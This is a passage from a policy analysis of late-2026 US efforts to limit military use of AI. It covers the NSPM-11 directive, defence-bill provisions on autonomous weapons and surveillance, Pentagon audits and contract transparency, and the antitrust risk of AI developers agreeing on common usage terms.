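President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June, giving Hegseth 90 days to update the directive, and that period ran out in early September. A week after the signing, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid revision could endanger American and allied troops if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. He asked for information, but Congress could require particular content in the directive only by passing a law.

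The same memorandum could make it harder for developers to enforce their limits. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system that American forces depend on without prior approval, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). A developer that discovered a breach of contract on such a system would therefore need the government's permission to suspend service. The rule makes sense when a soldier is using the model in combat, but it also applies when the user is breaking the contract.

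### Bills in Congress

The main chance to put limits into law is the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027. Congress passes a version of this defence act every year, so members attach proposals that might not pass alone. Liang (2026) compared the main versions in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. The committee took most of the text on autonomous weapons from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and its Republican majority accepted that text. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The draft would also write the directive's review process into law and forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

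The draft would not enact Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare. It largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" without specifying what that judgment would involve, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. It would, however, partly address Anthropic's concern about reliability by setting testing standards. The office that would check the results faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

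Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Senate draft does not address the directive's waivers, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon could still use them. They suggest that a detailed law could expire after a year or two, which would force Congress to revisit it as the technology changed. An expiry date is risky for people who want a lasting limit, because opponents would only have to block the renewal.

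The House version is looser. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its own policy, which would have to identify the commanders responsible for authorising, supervising and stopping an autonomous weapon. After a mistake, investigators would at least know which commanders were responsible for the weapon.

Surveillance has received less attention. Liang found the Senate draft less specific on domestic surveillance than rival proposals from Democratic senators, including Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin. In April 2024 the House passed an earlier bill to stop law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying records that they would otherwise need a court's permission to get, but it lapsed without a Senate vote.

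Disputes unrelated to AI have held up the defence bill. In June the Democrats' *House Armed Services Committee Minority Summary* described the House bill, H.R. 8800, as strong bipartisan work. Republicans then added amendments on issues such as health care for transgender people, and on 22 July the House passed the bill by 219 votes to 206, with only six Democrats in favour. A week earlier, a Senate vote to begin debate had failed by 50 to 46. MeriTalk reported that the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, had objected to military action involving Iran and to the size of the budget.

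A vote on a compromise was unlikely before the November elections, according to the American Subcontractors Association's *FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still working from the House's bill and the Senate committee's draft in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. On 22 October the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, was still urging Congress to include strong limits. Any bill not passed by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its supporters have to start again.

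### Audits and published contracts

Congress has already ordered an assessment of the AI models the Pentagon uses, but the Pentagon will conduct it. The 2026 defence act set up a team for this under the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the same office that awarded Anthropic its contract in 2025. The team has until June 2027 to write its method and until January 2028 to apply it to the Pentagon's major AI systems. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so a powerful surveillance tool used by only forty analysts would not qualify.

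Both versions of the new defence bill would also have the Pentagon track AI incidents. The Senate version would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This should help engineers find faults, but it will not reveal a forbidden use in which the model works correctly, such as identifying everyone at a protest.

An independent audit would instead have to check whether the customer used the model for something the contract forbids. The Pentagon's inspector general has the necessary clearances and could publish a short unclassified finding each year. A developer can propose this in negotiations but cannot make the inspector general do it. Congress could require the inspector general to do it and agencies to keep the logs necessary for the audit.

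Publishing the contract is simpler. Outsiders have not seen the full terms of any of the eight classified-network deals. A law could require agencies to publish the usage terms of every AI contract, except technical details that would help an enemy. The Pentagon might object that adversaries would learn what American forces have promised not to do. That worry is reasonable for a particular operation, but much less so for a general ban on tracking Americans.

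Without waiting for such a law, a developer can publish its standard terms for government customers and report each year how many exceptions it has granted. Google began publishing counts of government requests for its users' data in 2010, and in 2015 Congress expressly allowed companies to report the number of national security requests in broad ranges. Counts of exceptions would make it harder for a developer to abandon its limits quietly, unless it was willing to publish a false number. They would not reveal a secret breach by the customer.

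### Could developers agree on common terms?

If developers agreed to insist on the same two bans, the Pentagon would have fewer alternatives, but the agreement might violate the Sherman Act of 1890, which bars competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

A good cause is a weak defence for competitors accused of an illegal boycott. In 1983 about a hundred lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, D.C., stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held that their boycott was illegal, although many people agreed that the fees had been too low. AI developers could argue that they weren't seeking more money, and a court might then weigh the benefits of their agreement against the harm. But they would still be competitors jointly refusing to serve a government customer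 except on agreed terms.

Each developer may decide independently to adopt the same terms. A university or professional body could publish a template clause, and each company could choose whether to use it. The legal risk would rise if the companies discussed who would insist on the clause or promised one another not to give it up.

Even public statements can lead to a lawsuit. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The subscribers will probably need more than similar speeches, because the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel behaviour and a bare claim of conspiracy are not enough. But even a weak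 case can make companies' lawyers nervous about any public statement that sounds like a joint position on military contracts.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published experts' views in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A waiver for safety talks might not cover contract terms, since agreeing on how to test a model is different from agreeing on whom to sell it to.

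Companies can already ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement. The department would have a conflict of interest here, because it also defends the Pentagon against Anthropic in court. The Attorney General had a similar conflict over the oil companies' files in 1957.

Developers can act together more safely by lobbying for a law. Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court has generally protected competitors from antitrust liability when they campaign jointly for a law, even one that would reduce competition. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could therefore jointly ask Congress to ban the uses all three say they oppose. Such a law would also bind agencies that build their own models or download open-weight ones, which no agreement among developers could do.
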